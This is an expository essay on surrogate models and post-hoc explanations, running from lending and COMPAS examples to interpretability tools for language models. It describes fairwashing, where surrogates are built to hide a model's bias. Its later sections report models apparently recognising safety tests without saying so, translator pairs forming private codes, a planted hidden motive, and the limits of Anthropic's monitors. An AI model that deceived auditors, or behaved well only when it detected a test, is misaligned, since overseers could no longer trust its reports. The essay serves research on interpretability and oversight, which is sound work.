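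The rule's errors also matter to people it classifies correctly. The applicant who earns 60 thousand and owes 20 thousand would conclude from the rule that she has to pay off 10 thousand, but the lender would approve her if she paid off about 2.7 thousand or earned 10 thousand more.

More questions would raise the surrogate's fidelity but make it harder to read. *DeforestVis* (Chatzimparmpas, Martins and colleagues, 2023) cites surrogate trees for image networks that ran to hundreds of levels, too many for anyone to follow. It also reports that people who tried Yuan and colleagues' system almost always looked at no more than two conditions at a time. The DeforestVis program therefore combines the weighted votes of many one-question trees and lets the user decide how many to add.

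### Nail fungus and diabetes

Bastani and colleagues used a surrogate to find a fault in a random forest, a model that combines the predictions of many decision trees. The forest predicted the risk of type 2 diabetes from 384 facts about each patient. The surrogate they extracted was a single tree with 31 nodes. One of its branches rated patients over 50 with high cholesterol as low risk if they had any of several unrelated diagnoses, including a fungal nail infection.

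A physician told the researchers that these conditions have no known connection with diabetes, and suggested that patients diagnosed with them had at least seen a doctor in the past year, and that the doctor might have advised them on lowering their risk. The records were consistent with this. Among patients over 50 with high cholesterol, those with no previous visits had a higher risk of diabetes than those with one. A clinic that relied on the forest might therefore withdraw preventive care from people who were healthier only because they had received it.

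The researchers confirmed that the pattern was present in the forest as well as the tree, so it is a real property of the model. Ranking features by importance would have missed it, because none of these diagnoses was in the forest's top 40. Abdominal pain, for example, had a very slight positive correlation with high risk among all patients (0.008) but a negative one among those over 50 with high cholesterol (−0.098).

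Bastani and colleagues also tested whether people could read the tree. They gave 46 graduate students with a background in machine learning questions about the tree and about a shorter rule list for the same forest. When asked which parts of the surrogate mattered for a particular group of patients, 91% answered correctly with the tree and 65% with the list. In a rule list, each rule applies only if no earlier rule does, and many students lost track of this.

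A single branch of an extracted tree may still misrepresent the forest. When the researchers extracted ten trees from the same forest, using 20,000 sampled cases for each split, on average only 67% of the corresponding nodes matched between any two trees, compared with 25% for an older method. The finding about nail fungus is convincing because the researchers checked it against the forest and the patients' records.

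### COMPAS from the outside

Nobody outside the company could make that kind of check on COMPAS, a secret risk score that US courts use. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica fitted a logistic regression to the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida. This simple model estimates a probability from a weighted sum of factors. In ProPublica's model, being African American raised a defendant's score even after allowing for criminal history and sex.

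Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, reject using ProPublica's regression to infer the hidden formula of COMPAS. They say the regression assumed that each extra year of age changed the result by the same amount, and they argue that COMPAS does not work like that.

Three more applicants to the invented lender show why such an assumption matters. All earn 40 thousand. Two are men, who owe nothing and 20 thousand, and score 10 and −30. The third is a woman who owes 10 thousand and scores 0. An analyst who assumes that debt has a steady effect and allows for sex will get

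$$s = 10 - 2D + 10W$$

where *W* is 1 for a woman and 0 for a man. This fits all three scores perfectly, and it appears to show that the lender gives women 10 extra points. The lender's formula does not contain sex at all. The regression needed the extra 10 points because the real effect of debt is curved.

To find out how COMPAS depends on age, Rudin and colleagues started from its documentation. It describes the score as a weighted sum of age, age at first arrest and several subscales, which the company calculates from 137 questionnaire variables. Only the two ages can lower the score, so the lowest scores at any given age should belong to people with no earlier record. If the documentation is right, these scores should form a straight line when plotted against age. They form a bent line instead, with the general score falling by about 0.056 a year up to age 33, 0.032 a year from then until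 50, and 0.021 a year after that. After subtracting this curve, Rudin and colleagues conclude that COMPAS does not necessarily depend on race.

Their evidence supports only the claim that COMPAS does not necessarily depend on race. They had no data for the 12 items in the work and education subscale or the 10 in the substance abuse subscale. One questionnaire item is about how hard the person finds it to get a job above the minimum wage, and the answer could partly stand in for race. Their reconstruction is also a surrogate with its own assumptions, and they accept that only the designers of COMPAS could verify it. They have given a good reason to distrust ProPublica's regression, but they have not shown that the COMPAS formula treats the two groups alike.

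*In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning* (2020) goes further and describes ProPublica's findings as not validated. That is too sweeping, because ProPublica also compared how often the score was wrong about black and white defendants, which requires no assumptions about the formula. Rudin and colleagues answer this comparison differently, by showing that a model based only on age would be just as "unfair" by ProPublica's measure. Their argument concerns what the measure means and does not refute the difference in error rates.

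Anyone able to run COMPAS on invented cases could have quickly settled how its scores depend on age by changing only a defendant's age. ProPublica and Rudin's team had only scores the company had already produced for real people, whose age, record and circumstances varied together. A surrogate model fitted to such data can match the scores well and still attribute them to the wrong feature.

### Surrogates built to reassure

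ProPublica's surrogate may have shown a bias that was not in the formula. A company has more reason to publish a surrogate that hides a real bias, and Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) showed in *Fairwashing* how it could do so deliberately. Fairwashing means giving the false impression that an unfair model is fair. Their program, LaundryML, generates many rule lists that imitate the model and scores each one for fidelity and fairness. The company can then publish a list that does well on both. Experiments on real datasets showed that this was feasible.

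High fidelity gives little protection. Suppose a lender approves 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. A surrogate that approves 50 of each looks perfectly even-handed, and it need disagree with the lender about only 10 men and 10 women, so its fidelity can be 90%. More generally, if two groups are the same size and their approval rates differ by *g*, a surrogate can hide the whole difference and still have a fidelity of

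$$1 - \frac{g}{2}$$

The TREPAN trees, which were not built to mislead, had fidelities between 86% and 96%, so 90% would not look odd to an auditor. Measuring fidelity separately for men and women would not help, since it is 90% for both. The auditor would have to look at the direction of the errors, because the people the surrogate gets wrong are all men the lender approved or women the lender refused. Comparing the lender's own decisions about men and women would be simpler, as it would be with the attack on LIME and SHAP.

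A simple model with perfect fidelity can still conceal discrimination. Suppose a lender refuses everyone from one ethnic group and approves everyone else. If all the applicants from that group live in one district, and no other applicants live there, then the rule "refuse anyone from that district" matches every decision without mentioning ethnicity. An auditor could expose this by submitting applications for invented people from the same group with addresses in other districts.

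Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, developed a way to generate surrogates that match a model closely but misrepresent its biases, and tested them on domain experts. The misleading surrogates manipulated how much the experts trusted the model. Expertise did not protect them, which is unsurprising if the surrogates contained nothing an expert would object to. Masters, Gallagher and colleagues also ran a user study, and argue that people tend to overtrust explanations and so can be deceived by output that follows all the recommended practices. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) adds that fairwashing prevents rejected applicants from contesting an unfair decision, since they do not know about it.

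An honest company can still publish a deceptive explanation. *When Explanations Deceive* (Tekkesinoglu, 2026) separates intentional from unintentional deception and traces the problem to technical limits, human biases and organisational priorities, as well as malice. A bank that published the debt rule in good faith would mislead the applicant who earns 80 thousand as badly as one that published it to put her off.

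### False models in science and in AI

Rudin thinks that some error is inevitable. "Explanations must be wrong", she writes in a passage that Páez quotes, because a surrogate that matched the original completely would equal it, and nobody would need the original. Two models can give the same answers by different calculations, so matching outputs would not make them the same model. This strengthens her practical point, since anyone who had a perfect and readable surrogate ought to use it. Her argument does not show how much harm the errors do.

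Other critics think the harm is fundamental. Babic and colleagues call what people get from post-hoc accounts "ersatz understanding". As Fleisher presents their argument, a surrogate calculates its answers differently from the original and sometimes gives different answers, and anything with both of these defects probably gives no significant understanding of the original. He accepts that surrogates have both defects but rejects the general claim, because many successful scientific models have them too.

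One of his examples is the ideal gas law,

$$PV = nRT$$

which relates the pressure *P*, volume *V* and temperature *T* of an amount *n* of gas, with *R* a constant. It treats molecules as if they took up almost no space and did not attract one another, which is false. Another is a model of vampire bats, which feed companions that have failed to find blood. Biologists explain this as a repeated game in which animals that return favours do better in the long run. The model assumes that bats always interact in pairs, reproduce without sex and belong to an infinite population. Students of either model still learn something true about gases or bats.

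According to Fleisher, such falsehoods, called idealisations, help in three ways:

- They make the model simple enough to grasp.
- They flag what makes no difference, by setting it to zero.
- They bring out one pattern by setting aside others, even when those others do make a difference.

He argues that LIME's models have the same benefits, and means the defence to cover surrogates more widely.

The debt rule is simple, but the second and third benefits conflict here. The rule leaves out income. If the omission is meant as a flag, it signals to the applicant that income makes no difference, which is false. If it is meant only to bring out the effect of debt, it is a fair simplification, but the applicant needs to know that income matters too. Physicists learn which kind of omission the gas law makes when they learn the law, but the applicant can't work this out from "approve if debt is at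 most 10 thousand".

Páez also thinks that false models can give understanding, but he denies that surrogates are idealisations in either of the usual senses. Scientists introduce some idealisations because the full calculation is too hard for now, and hope to remove them later. Nobody hopes to do this with a surrogate, because adding detail until it was accurate would only recreate the opaque model. Other idealisations leave out whatever is irrelevant, so the causes that remain must be the true ones. Surrogates fail this test too, because several can imitate the same model about equally well while using different features.

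He therefore treats the simplest surrogates, which he calls toy surrogate models, as tools that only have to be "true enough" for their users' purposes. He requires that such a model approximate the original reasonably well and that studies have shown its intended users can understand it. One of his examples is Bastani and colleagues' diabetes tree, which he thinks would help patients most of all, because it shows how lower cholesterol and less smoking can change their classification.

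This example shows that whether a surrogate is true enough depends on its purpose. The tree was true enough for researchers to find a fault in the forest, but a patient who read it as medical advice could conclude that a fungal nail infection protects against diabetes. Páez's two conditions would not prevent this, because neither requires anyone to check where the surrogate is wrong or whether the original model reflects real causes. He does say that a surrogate provides only correlations, which people still have to investigate, but a patient cannot do that.

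Two of Páez's other examples seem not to be surrogates. Letham and colleagues' decision lists, which predict strokes, come from rules that a program found in patient data, as Páez says. Bastani and colleagues also class them with readable models that people can use in place of opaque ones. Jung and colleagues' checklists for bail decisions also appear to come directly from data. The checklists used only a defendant's age and past failures to appear in court, and did about as well as random forests with 64 features.

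These are good examples for Rudin's case that readable models can replace opaque ones, but they don't show how the opaque ones work. Two models that are each right 80% of the time on a yes-or-no question can disagree in as many as 40% of cases, if their mistakes are about different people. The confusion may also explain why Páez says that surrogates have no known ground truth to be checked against. Many models may fit a set of patient records equally well, and nobody may know which of them describes the real causes of strokes. But a surrogate's target is a finished program, and anyone with access can change one input and see whether the output changes.

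Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, asks what separates an idealisation from a deceptive distortion. She agrees with Fleisher that science has never required strict truth, but she does not think this justifies post-hoc methods in general. In her view, someone has to evaluate whether a given method's distortions are part of a successful idealisation. She finds that leading feature-importance methods and counterfactual explanations are subject to "idealization failure", and she suggests remedies. Fleisher's position is close to hers. He defends post-hoc methods only against the charge that they are hopeless in principle, and admits that many of them may not currently produce well-supported models.

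### Knowing where a simplification fails

The comparison with science is weakest on one point. Scientists usually know where an idealisation breaks down, and Fleisher himself notes that the limits of the gas law are well understood. Physicists can calculate them with the van der Waals equation, which corrects for the size of molecules and the attraction between them:

$$\Big(P + \frac{a n^2}{V^2}\Big)(V - nb) = nRT$$

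Here *a* and *b* are measured constants for each gas. For one mole of carbon dioxide (44 grams) at 27°C in a 25-litre container, the two equations give pressures within half a per cent of each other. In a half-litre container, the ideal law gives about 50 bar and the corrected one about 40. An engineer can therefore use the ideal law for the large container but not for the small one.

The debt rule has limits just as definite. At an income of *I* thousand, where *I* is at least 30, the lender's real limit on debt is

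$$D_{\max} = \sqrt{10\,(I - 30)}$$

At 40 thousand this is exactly 10 thousand, so the rule is right for every debt. At 35 thousand it is about 7.1 thousand, so the rule wrongly approves anyone who owes between 7.1 and 10 thousand. At 70 thousand it is 20 thousand, so the rule wrongly refuses anyone who owes more than 10 and up to 20 thousand. But this calculation requires the formula, and an applicant who had the formula would not need the rule. She will probably receive only the rule, perhaps with a note that it is 80% faithful.

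Fleisher anticipates part of this worry. He replies that people can understand bat evolution or the climate only through imperfect models, and that they should judge surrogates by the same standards, such as how well they predict. This reply understates how thoroughly a computer program can be tested. A biologist cannot rerun evolution with one thing changed, but a lender can run its model on a million invented applicants overnight and publish a map of where the surrogate goes wrong. When users do not know a surrogate's limits, it is usually because nobody has looked for them or the owner has not shared them. A surrogate published with such a map would be much more like the gas law.

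### Fitting everything observed so far

Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2026) propose a different standard in *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box*. A surrogate must give the same answer as the opaque model in every case on record, but it carries no guarantee for untried cases. They take this standard from constructive empiricism, the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's view that a good scientific theory has to fit what people can observe but need not be true about what they cannot. If the surrogate and the model disagree on a new case, the surrogate is revised through a documented procedure, and auditors can trace each part of the surrogate back to the cases that shaped it.

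One surrogate model imitates a small neural network that sorts abalone, a kind of shellfish, into three classes by age. The surrogate describes the network's answers with boxes. Each box covers a range of values for up to three measurements, such as shell length, and has one class attached. After 4,177 cases, the surrogate had 20 boxes and matched the network on every case. Along the way, 187 of the cases (4.5%) had required a revision.

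The surrogate has only 20 boxes, but to find which ones apply to a new shellfish, a user must first run the original network, which has four hidden layers, and then use LIME to pick the measurements that counted most towards the network's answer. The 20 boxes belong to 16 different sets of measurements, so at least 12 of those sets have a single box and therefore a single class. For every recorded case in those sets, LIME's choice of measurements was enough to determine the class. Much of the surrogate's success depends on information that LIME has already extracted from the network, and LIME can give different results on different runs.

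A match on past cases also promises less than it seems to. Consider a surrogate for the invented lender that approves people who

- owe at most 10 thousand and earn at least 35 thousand, or
- owe at most 20 thousand and earn at least 70 thousand.

The surrogate matches all ten decisions in the table, so it meets the new standard. If the eleventh applicant earns 35 thousand and owes 10 thousand, the surrogate approves her, but the lender gives her a score of −5 and refuses. Müller and colleagues' procedure would then correct the surrogate, but too late for an applicant who had already relied on it.

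Van Fraassen's own standard is harder to meet, because it covers everything observable, including what nobody has observed yet. Anyone with access to a model can observe its answer to any input, so on that standard a surrogate would have to be right everywhere, which Rudin considers impossible. Müller and colleagues set an achievable standard, and their record of past cases shows where people have tested the surrogate and where they have not, which a fidelity score does not. If the lender's record contained nobody with a high income and a moderate debt, an auditor could submit a few such applications herself instead of waiting for real customers to reveal the error.

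## The same methods applied to language models

Counterfactual probes, surrogates and visualisations all have versions for language models, the networks behind chatbots, but text makes each harder to use. A language model reads a prompt as tokens, which are mostly words or parts of words, and writes its answer one token at a time, usually with a random draw at each step. A program can vary a loan application by raising or lowering its figures, but it can't vary the wording of a prompt that way. Adding "not" can reverse a prompt's meaning, while a paraphrase that replaces nearly every word may preserve it, so the usual distance formulas are little help in finding the nearest counterfactual. The output is also text, so someone has to choose which aspect of it to measure.

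### Edited prompts

Suppose a company uses a language model to shortlist job applicants. An auditor can submit the same CV twice and change only the name, from Gerald to Chloe. One pair of answers proves little, because the model may give different answers even to identical CVs. She has to submit each version many times and compare the rates. If the model shortlists Gerald 60% of the time and Chloe 50%, and she runs each version 30 times, the standard error of the difference (the typical size of chance variation) is

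$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{30} + \frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{30}} \approx 0.13$$

or 13 percentage points, which is more than the gap she is looking for. With 1,000 runs of each version it falls to about 2 points. Even then, Gerald sounds older than Chloe as well as male, so she would need other pairs of names to separate age from sex.

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) automated this kind of experiment. Their system, CHIVE, runs a model 30 times on each of tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations. A second model reads the answers and flags unexpected behaviour. An AI agent then tests possible causes in 5 to 15 experiments, each time editing the prompt and collecting new answers. An investigation costs roughly \$1–2.

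In one case, a user asked the model Gemma-3-27B to explain a script containing a function that picks random numbers. The function multiplies a random fraction by its first input, "max", rounds down and adds its second input, "min", so inputs of 10 and 2 give whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the wrong range, such as 2 to 9, in 26 of 30 answers. When the agent renamed the inputs "a" and "b", which doesn't change how the function works, the error appeared in only 1 of 30 answers. The names "upper" and "lower" also triggered the error, while "multiplier" and "offset" suppressed it. This is convincing evidence that Gemma relied on the names instead of working through the arithmetic.

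Other causes were harder to guess. A model turned a light-hearted comedy into a story of psychological decline because the prompt contained the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted". With "I love being accepted", the story stayed a comedy.

Karvonen and colleagues trust the measured effects of the edits more than the agent's written explanations, many of which are probably incomplete or partly wrong. For their main tests, they excluded edits that changed several things at once and behaviour that shifted for no apparent reason, such as a character's name changing from Sarah to Anna after a trivial rewording.

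### Asking the model for its own counterfactual

Asking the model what would have changed its answer would take much less work. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* and found a trade-off. Models asked for a counterfactual usually gave one that did change the decision, but it altered far more than necessary. When asked for the smallest change that would work, they usually suggested one too small to have any effect.

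Neither answer is much use, as the example of the invented lender shows. Suppose a language model makes the lending decisions and follows the lender's formula. The applicant who earns 40 thousand and owes 20 thousand asks it what would have got her the loan. "An income of 200 thousand and no debt" is correct, but she could have guessed that. "A debt of 19 thousand" is wrong, because it would bring her score only to −26.1, and it would not help her find the real limit of 10 thousand.

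Mayne and colleagues found that models do not spontaneously try to predict their own behaviour when they answer such questions, and that telling them to do so did not significantly improve the results. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), a later paper by Mayne and others, argues that models' explanations of themselves do help people or programs predict what the models will do. The two findings are compatible, since an explanation can improve predictions without showing exactly where a decision changes.

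Training helps too. Karvonen and colleagues trained two models to predict whether an edit would change their own behaviour, using the results of earlier experiments as the right answers. Both improved substantially, to about the level of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model that saw only the transcript. To check whether the models were using knowledge of themselves that an outsider lacks, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on data about themselves and on data about each other. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. The researchers therefore found no sign that a model has better access to the causes of its behaviour than an outsider with the same evidence.

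Training the models to explain themselves in their own words worked less well. The explanations helped weak models predict the effects of edits but misled strong ones, because the explanations contained confident, specific counterfactuals that were often wrong.

A model's explanation of its own decisions is weaker evidence than a direct probe because it is more output from the same model. Nothing in how a model generates text requires "I would have approved a debt of 15 thousand" to match what it would do with that application. A probe submits the application and records the decision. Anyone who can ask the model for a counterfactual can usually run the probe too, so these explanations are most useful for choosing which edits to try first.

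### Replacement models and attribution graphs

A surrogate can imitate how a language model's output changes with its input, as LIME does when it deletes words from a newsgroup post. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a method from Anthropic that instead builds a surrogate for part of the model's internal computation.

Each layer of a typical language model has two main parts. Attention moves information between tokens, and a block of ordinary neurons called an MLP then processes the information at each token separately. The researchers train a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce what the MLPs put out. It is made of units called features, of which only a few should be active at a time, in the hope that each will have one recognisable meaning. In simplified form, training minimises

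$$\sum_l \lVert \hat{y}_l - y_l \rVert^2 + \lambda\,P$$

where $y_l$ is the real output of the MLP in layer *l*, $\hat{y}_l$ is the transcoder's version, *P* is a penalty that grows as more features are active, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A feature reads from one layer but can contribute to the output of that layer and all later ones, which shortens the chains of steps that people have to follow.

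Substituting the transcoder for the MLPs gives a replacement model. For a small 18-layer language model, the largest replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on about half of the test prompts. That is low fidelity compared with the surrogate trees for tabular data, although choosing among tens of thousands of tokens is much harder than choosing between "approve" and "refuse".

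To study a single prompt, the researchers therefore make a local version. They add back the transcoder's error, so if an MLP's output was 5 and the features supplied 4.6, the program adds a constant 0.4. They also fix the attention pattern, meaning how much each token draws on each earlier one, at its original values. The local version then gives exactly the same output as the original for that prompt. Because the errors and attention pattern are fixed, the input to each feature is a plain sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and errors. A program can draw these contributions as arrows in an attribution graph, which it prunes to the strongest paths.

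One graph, for a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas, had a path from "Dallas" through features for Texas to features that favour the answer "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas activity in the original model with activity for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento". This intervention is stronger evidence than the exact match, which would occur even with a useless transcoder because the added errors would correct everything it got wrong.

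Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a graph of this kind to study how Claude Opus 4.6 responded to a wrong tool result. They gave Claude an arithmetic problem to solve with a calculation tool, which they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. Claude reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. It had worked out the answer before it called the tool. In the graph, a feature for numbers ending in 91, active since Claude read the problem, outweighed a feature for numbers ending in 92 from the tool's result.

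The method's developers state several limits. A graph doesn't show how the model's attention was directed, which is sometimes the most interesting part. The errors appear as unexplained nodes. The transcoder may also reach the same outputs as the original by a different route. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a companion paper, reports that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts the team tried.

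This is a surrogate even though it uses the model's internal activity, because the features belong to the second network and the original has no part that corresponds exactly to "Texas". Cammarata says that such decompositions generally involve training a second model to approximate the network and then studying that one. He thinks that researchers could often study the original's neurons directly. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) goes further and treats every account of a network's insides as a surrogate, fitted to answer a chosen range of questions. On this view, a graph needs the same checks as a tree fitted to a lender's decisions.

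A readable substitute for part of a model can reproduce most of the original's activity and still lose much of what the original could do. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated this loss for sparse autoencoders, an older kind of decomposition that rewrites a layer's activity as a combination of a few features. Inserting one of the best autoencoders at a single layer usually made a language model predict only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. The estimate is for the autoencoders of 2024 and does not apply directly to transcoders.

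### From example texts to translations

To find out what a feature responds to, researchers usually collect the texts that activate it most strongly, and a person or another model reads them and writes a label. These examples can mislead, just as photographs can for an image network. If the top twenty texts are all about bridges in San Francisco, the feature may respond to bridges, to the city or to tourist guides, so a label that fits those twenty can fail on other texts. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) tries to avoid the examples by training a language model to write a label directly from the list of numbers that defines the feature.

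A second approach reads a model's internal state, the numbers that one layer holds for one token, as a list of words. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, does this using slopes, as a gradient map does for pixels. It averages the slopes over many tokens to get one fixed rule per layer for turning a state into words. As with effect plots, the average can hide differences between cases. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some tokens contribute very noisy slopes that corrupt the average. Their improved version sorts the states into clusters, calculates slopes for each cluster, and learns to give little weight to the bad ones. In their preliminary tests, it revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning better than the original J-lens.

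Natural language autoencoders go from words to whole sentences. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues build one from two further copies of the language model under study. The first, the verbaliser, receives an internal state and writes a short description. The second, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to recover the state. They train the two together to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(z)\rVert^2$$

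where *h* is the original state, *z* is the description, *R*(*z*) is the reconstructed state and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over many cases. The reconstructor learns by ordinary error correction. The verbaliser learns by trial and error, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to a closer reconstruction.

Untrained copies produced nonsense, so the researchers first trained both on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of the preceding text. After this stage the descriptions typically recovered 30–40% of the variance in the states, and after full training 60–80%. Real states contain thousands of numbers, but suppose three states contain one number each, 1, 2 and 6. Their mean is 3, and the squared distances from it add up to 4 + 1 + 9 = 14. If the reconstructions are 2, 3 and 5, the squared errors add up to 3, so they recover 1 − 3/14, or 79%, of the variance.

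In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". At the end of that line, before the model had started the second, the description mentioned a rabbit. In another test, an early version of the same model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions referred to the user as Russian well before the reply began. This led the team to suspect, and then find, faulty training data that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers.

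### Checking the translations

A good reconstruction does not prove that a description is true. Suppose the verbaliser writes "the text mentions a ship" whenever the text is angry, and the reconstructor learns that "ship" means anger. The round trip from state to description and back would work perfectly, but the description would mislead a human reader. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) found that jointly trained pairs consistently developed such private codes in an artificial setting where the truth was known. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a related result from Chalnev, who independently developed a similar method. His descriptions identified the right state among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but he took this mostly as proof that the round trip worked, not that the descriptions were good.

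Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so the information was not hidden in the exact choice or order of words. However, this check would miss a code carried by the mention of the ship, because "vessel" or "navire" could carry it equally well.

Comparing the descriptions with the text is a better test of whether they are true. The descriptions contained false claims about the text at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly the same throughout training. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than claims about details. For example, a description of a passage on Korean historical records might wrongly name a particular chronicle. Claims that recurred across several neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true. But these checks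 cover only claims about the text the model has read. People most want to verify claims about what the model is computing internally, and there is no text to compare those with.

The researchers therefore also edited descriptions and used the edits to change the model's behaviour. For the couplet, they changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse and adjusted the rhyming words to match. They then ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's internal state. At a suitable strength, the new line ended in "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

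This might only show that inserting the idea of a mouse makes a model write about mice, but a second experiment counters that objection. Claude was asked for an odd number, but its instructions hinted that even numbers earned a reward, and it almost always gave an even one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description, and then altering the state to match, produced many more odd numbers than a random alteration did. The edit did not mention odd numbers, so the description had probably captured something that influenced the choice.

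Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether the descriptions of a model's internal states contain anything the model would not report if asked. They asked Qwen3-8B to judge the age of bloggers, the period of old books and the native language of people writing in English. For nearly all of the 32 phrasings of the question, it was more accurate when given descriptions of its internal states than when given the texts. The states evidently held information that the model did not use when it answered from the texts.

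They also reduced the false claims by adding a short final stage of training in which another model rewarded true statements about the text and penalised false ones. Using these rewards throughout training made the descriptions vague and full of hedges. After the early stages of training, the descriptions also became less informative about how Qwen solved mathematics problems, even though the reconstructions kept improving. This can happen because details that matter to an auditor may do little to improve the reconstruction.

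### What translations add to an investigation

Anthropic uses these translations to look for things that a model registers but does not write down. One worry is that models behave well in safety tests because they detect the test. In *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the descriptions showed signs that Claude had recognised the test in 16% of coding tests where it could have taken destructive actions, although it never wrote that it had. The figure was below 1% in real conversations. Nobody can check these percentages directly, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the signs tended to become rarer when they made the tests more realistic, as one would expect if the descriptions reflected something real.

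In another trial, an AI auditor had to find a hidden motive that researchers had trained into a model. The auditor had no access to the training data. It succeeded 12–15% of the time when it used the translator and less than 3% of the time when it didn't.

Karvonen and colleagues got a much less encouraging result with behaviour that nobody had planted. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 a transcript and a proposed edit to the prompt, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. Sometimes it could use a translator, a sparse autoencoder or an activation oracle, which answers questions about internal states. None of the three tools improved its predictions or those of two other predictor models. The translator's output usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but it stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that had an effect.

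They suggest that a planted motive is easier to find because it shows up as something that does not belong in the conversation. With the random-number function, "max" and "min" are already in the prompt, and the investigator needs to know whether they made a difference. Changing the names and running the model again answers this immediately, whereas a description of the model's state at that moment may not contain the answer.

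Karvonen and colleagues also question how much the translator contributed to its published successes. They re-examined four of these, including the Russian replies, and report that Opus could guess each cause from a description of the behaviour alone. This weakens the claim that the investigators needed the translator to come up with the ideas, but it does not show that they would have tried the right idea as soon without it.

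Translating a model's internal activity into text is most useful where editing the prompt cannot settle the question, such as when a model may have recognised a test without mentioning it. Lindsey, writing in December 2026, gives a related reason for his Anthropic team's change of direction over the previous year. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading what they write may catch fewer faults. He reports that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult to obtain, while translation is proving tractable. Anthropic already uses translation tools in some of its monitors for deployed models, but Lindsey does not consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Investigators can check a false alarm by rereading the transcript or running more tests, but if the translation omits a warning sign, they may never know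 there was anything to investigate.

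## What can be inferred from a faithful account

A post-hoc account can be correct and still mislead somebody who concludes too much from it. An applicant may take one correct counterfactual as a guide to how the lender treats everybody else. A medical researcher may mistake a correct description of what a model uses to detect a disease for a description of the disease. Several recent theorems concern the first kind of inference, from one account to the rest of the model. Philosophers of science have mostly studied the second, from the model to the world.

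### How much one account rules out

The applicant who earns 40 thousand and owes 20 thousand knows that the invented lender refused her and would have approved her with a debt of 10 thousand. Many formulas fit those two facts but give different decisions for other people, as the example of the second lender showed. Günther and colleagues built a general test on this idea. They start with every function the model could be, given what a person already knows about it and the one output she has seen, and remove those that don't fit the account. They call the account informative only if the remaining functions form a less complex set than the original, so ruling out a few odd functions is not enough.

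They measure complexity by how well a set of functions can match random noise. This is called Rademacher complexity. To calculate it, one draws *n* cases at random and tosses a coin for each, which gives it a label of +1 (approve) or −1 (refuse). One then finds the function in the set that agrees best with the coins:

$$\text{complexity} = \text{average of}\ \max_{g}\ \frac{c_1\,g(x_1) + c_2\,g(x_2) + \dots + c_n\,g(x_n)}{n}$$

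Here $c_i$ is the coin's label for case *i*, and $g(x_i)$ is a function's output for that case. "Max" picks the best-matching function in the set, and the average runs over many draws and tosses. If outputs run from −1 to 1, a set that can match every pattern of tosses scores 1, and a set with only one function scores 0.

Suppose two more applicants also earn 40 thousand but owe 5 and 15 thousand. Their coins can fall in four equally likely patterns. Suppose also that the first applicant knows the lender has a single debt limit for people with her income, which must be below her own debt of 20 thousand. The lender could then approve both of the others, refuse both, or approve only the one with the smaller debt. Each of these rules matches one pattern perfectly. For the fourth pattern, the best rule gets one label right and one wrong, which scores 0, so the average is 0.75. Once she learns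 that a debt of 10 thousand would have succeeded, she knows that the lender would approve the person who owes 5 thousand, and the average falls to 0.5. But if the lender might be using any rule, she learns nothing about debts of 5 or 15 thousand from the result for 10 thousand.

| What she knows | Complexity if there is one debt limit | Complexity if any rule is possible |
|---|---|---|
| Refused at 20 thousand | 0.75 | 1 |
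| Also: approved at 10 thousand | 0.5 | 1 |
| Also: refused everywhere between 10 and 20 thousand | 0 | 0.5 |

The theorems show that neither an ordinary counterfactual nor a gradient is informative if the model could be any differentiable function, meaning one that has a slope everywhere but may bend arbitrarily sharply. Such a function can have any slope at the applicant's own figures and turn the other way just beyond them. Capping the slope is not enough, because the slope must also change slowly. Günther and colleagues point out that even a function that stays very close to a straight line can have small, steep ripples, so you cannot infer its overall direction from its slope at one point.

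SHAP scores, which divide credit for an output among the features, are uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth. This is surprising because SHAP averages the model's output over much of the population. But a deep enough tree can put every randomly drawn case in its own tiny group, label each one by coin flip, and still produce the averages used to compute the SHAP scores. Anchors, rules meant to keep a decision fixed, are also uninformative for such trees if they have any exceptions. If a rule holds for 99% of the cases it covers, the tree can place the other 1% wherever necessary to match the coin flips. An anchor with no exceptions is informative however deep the tree is.

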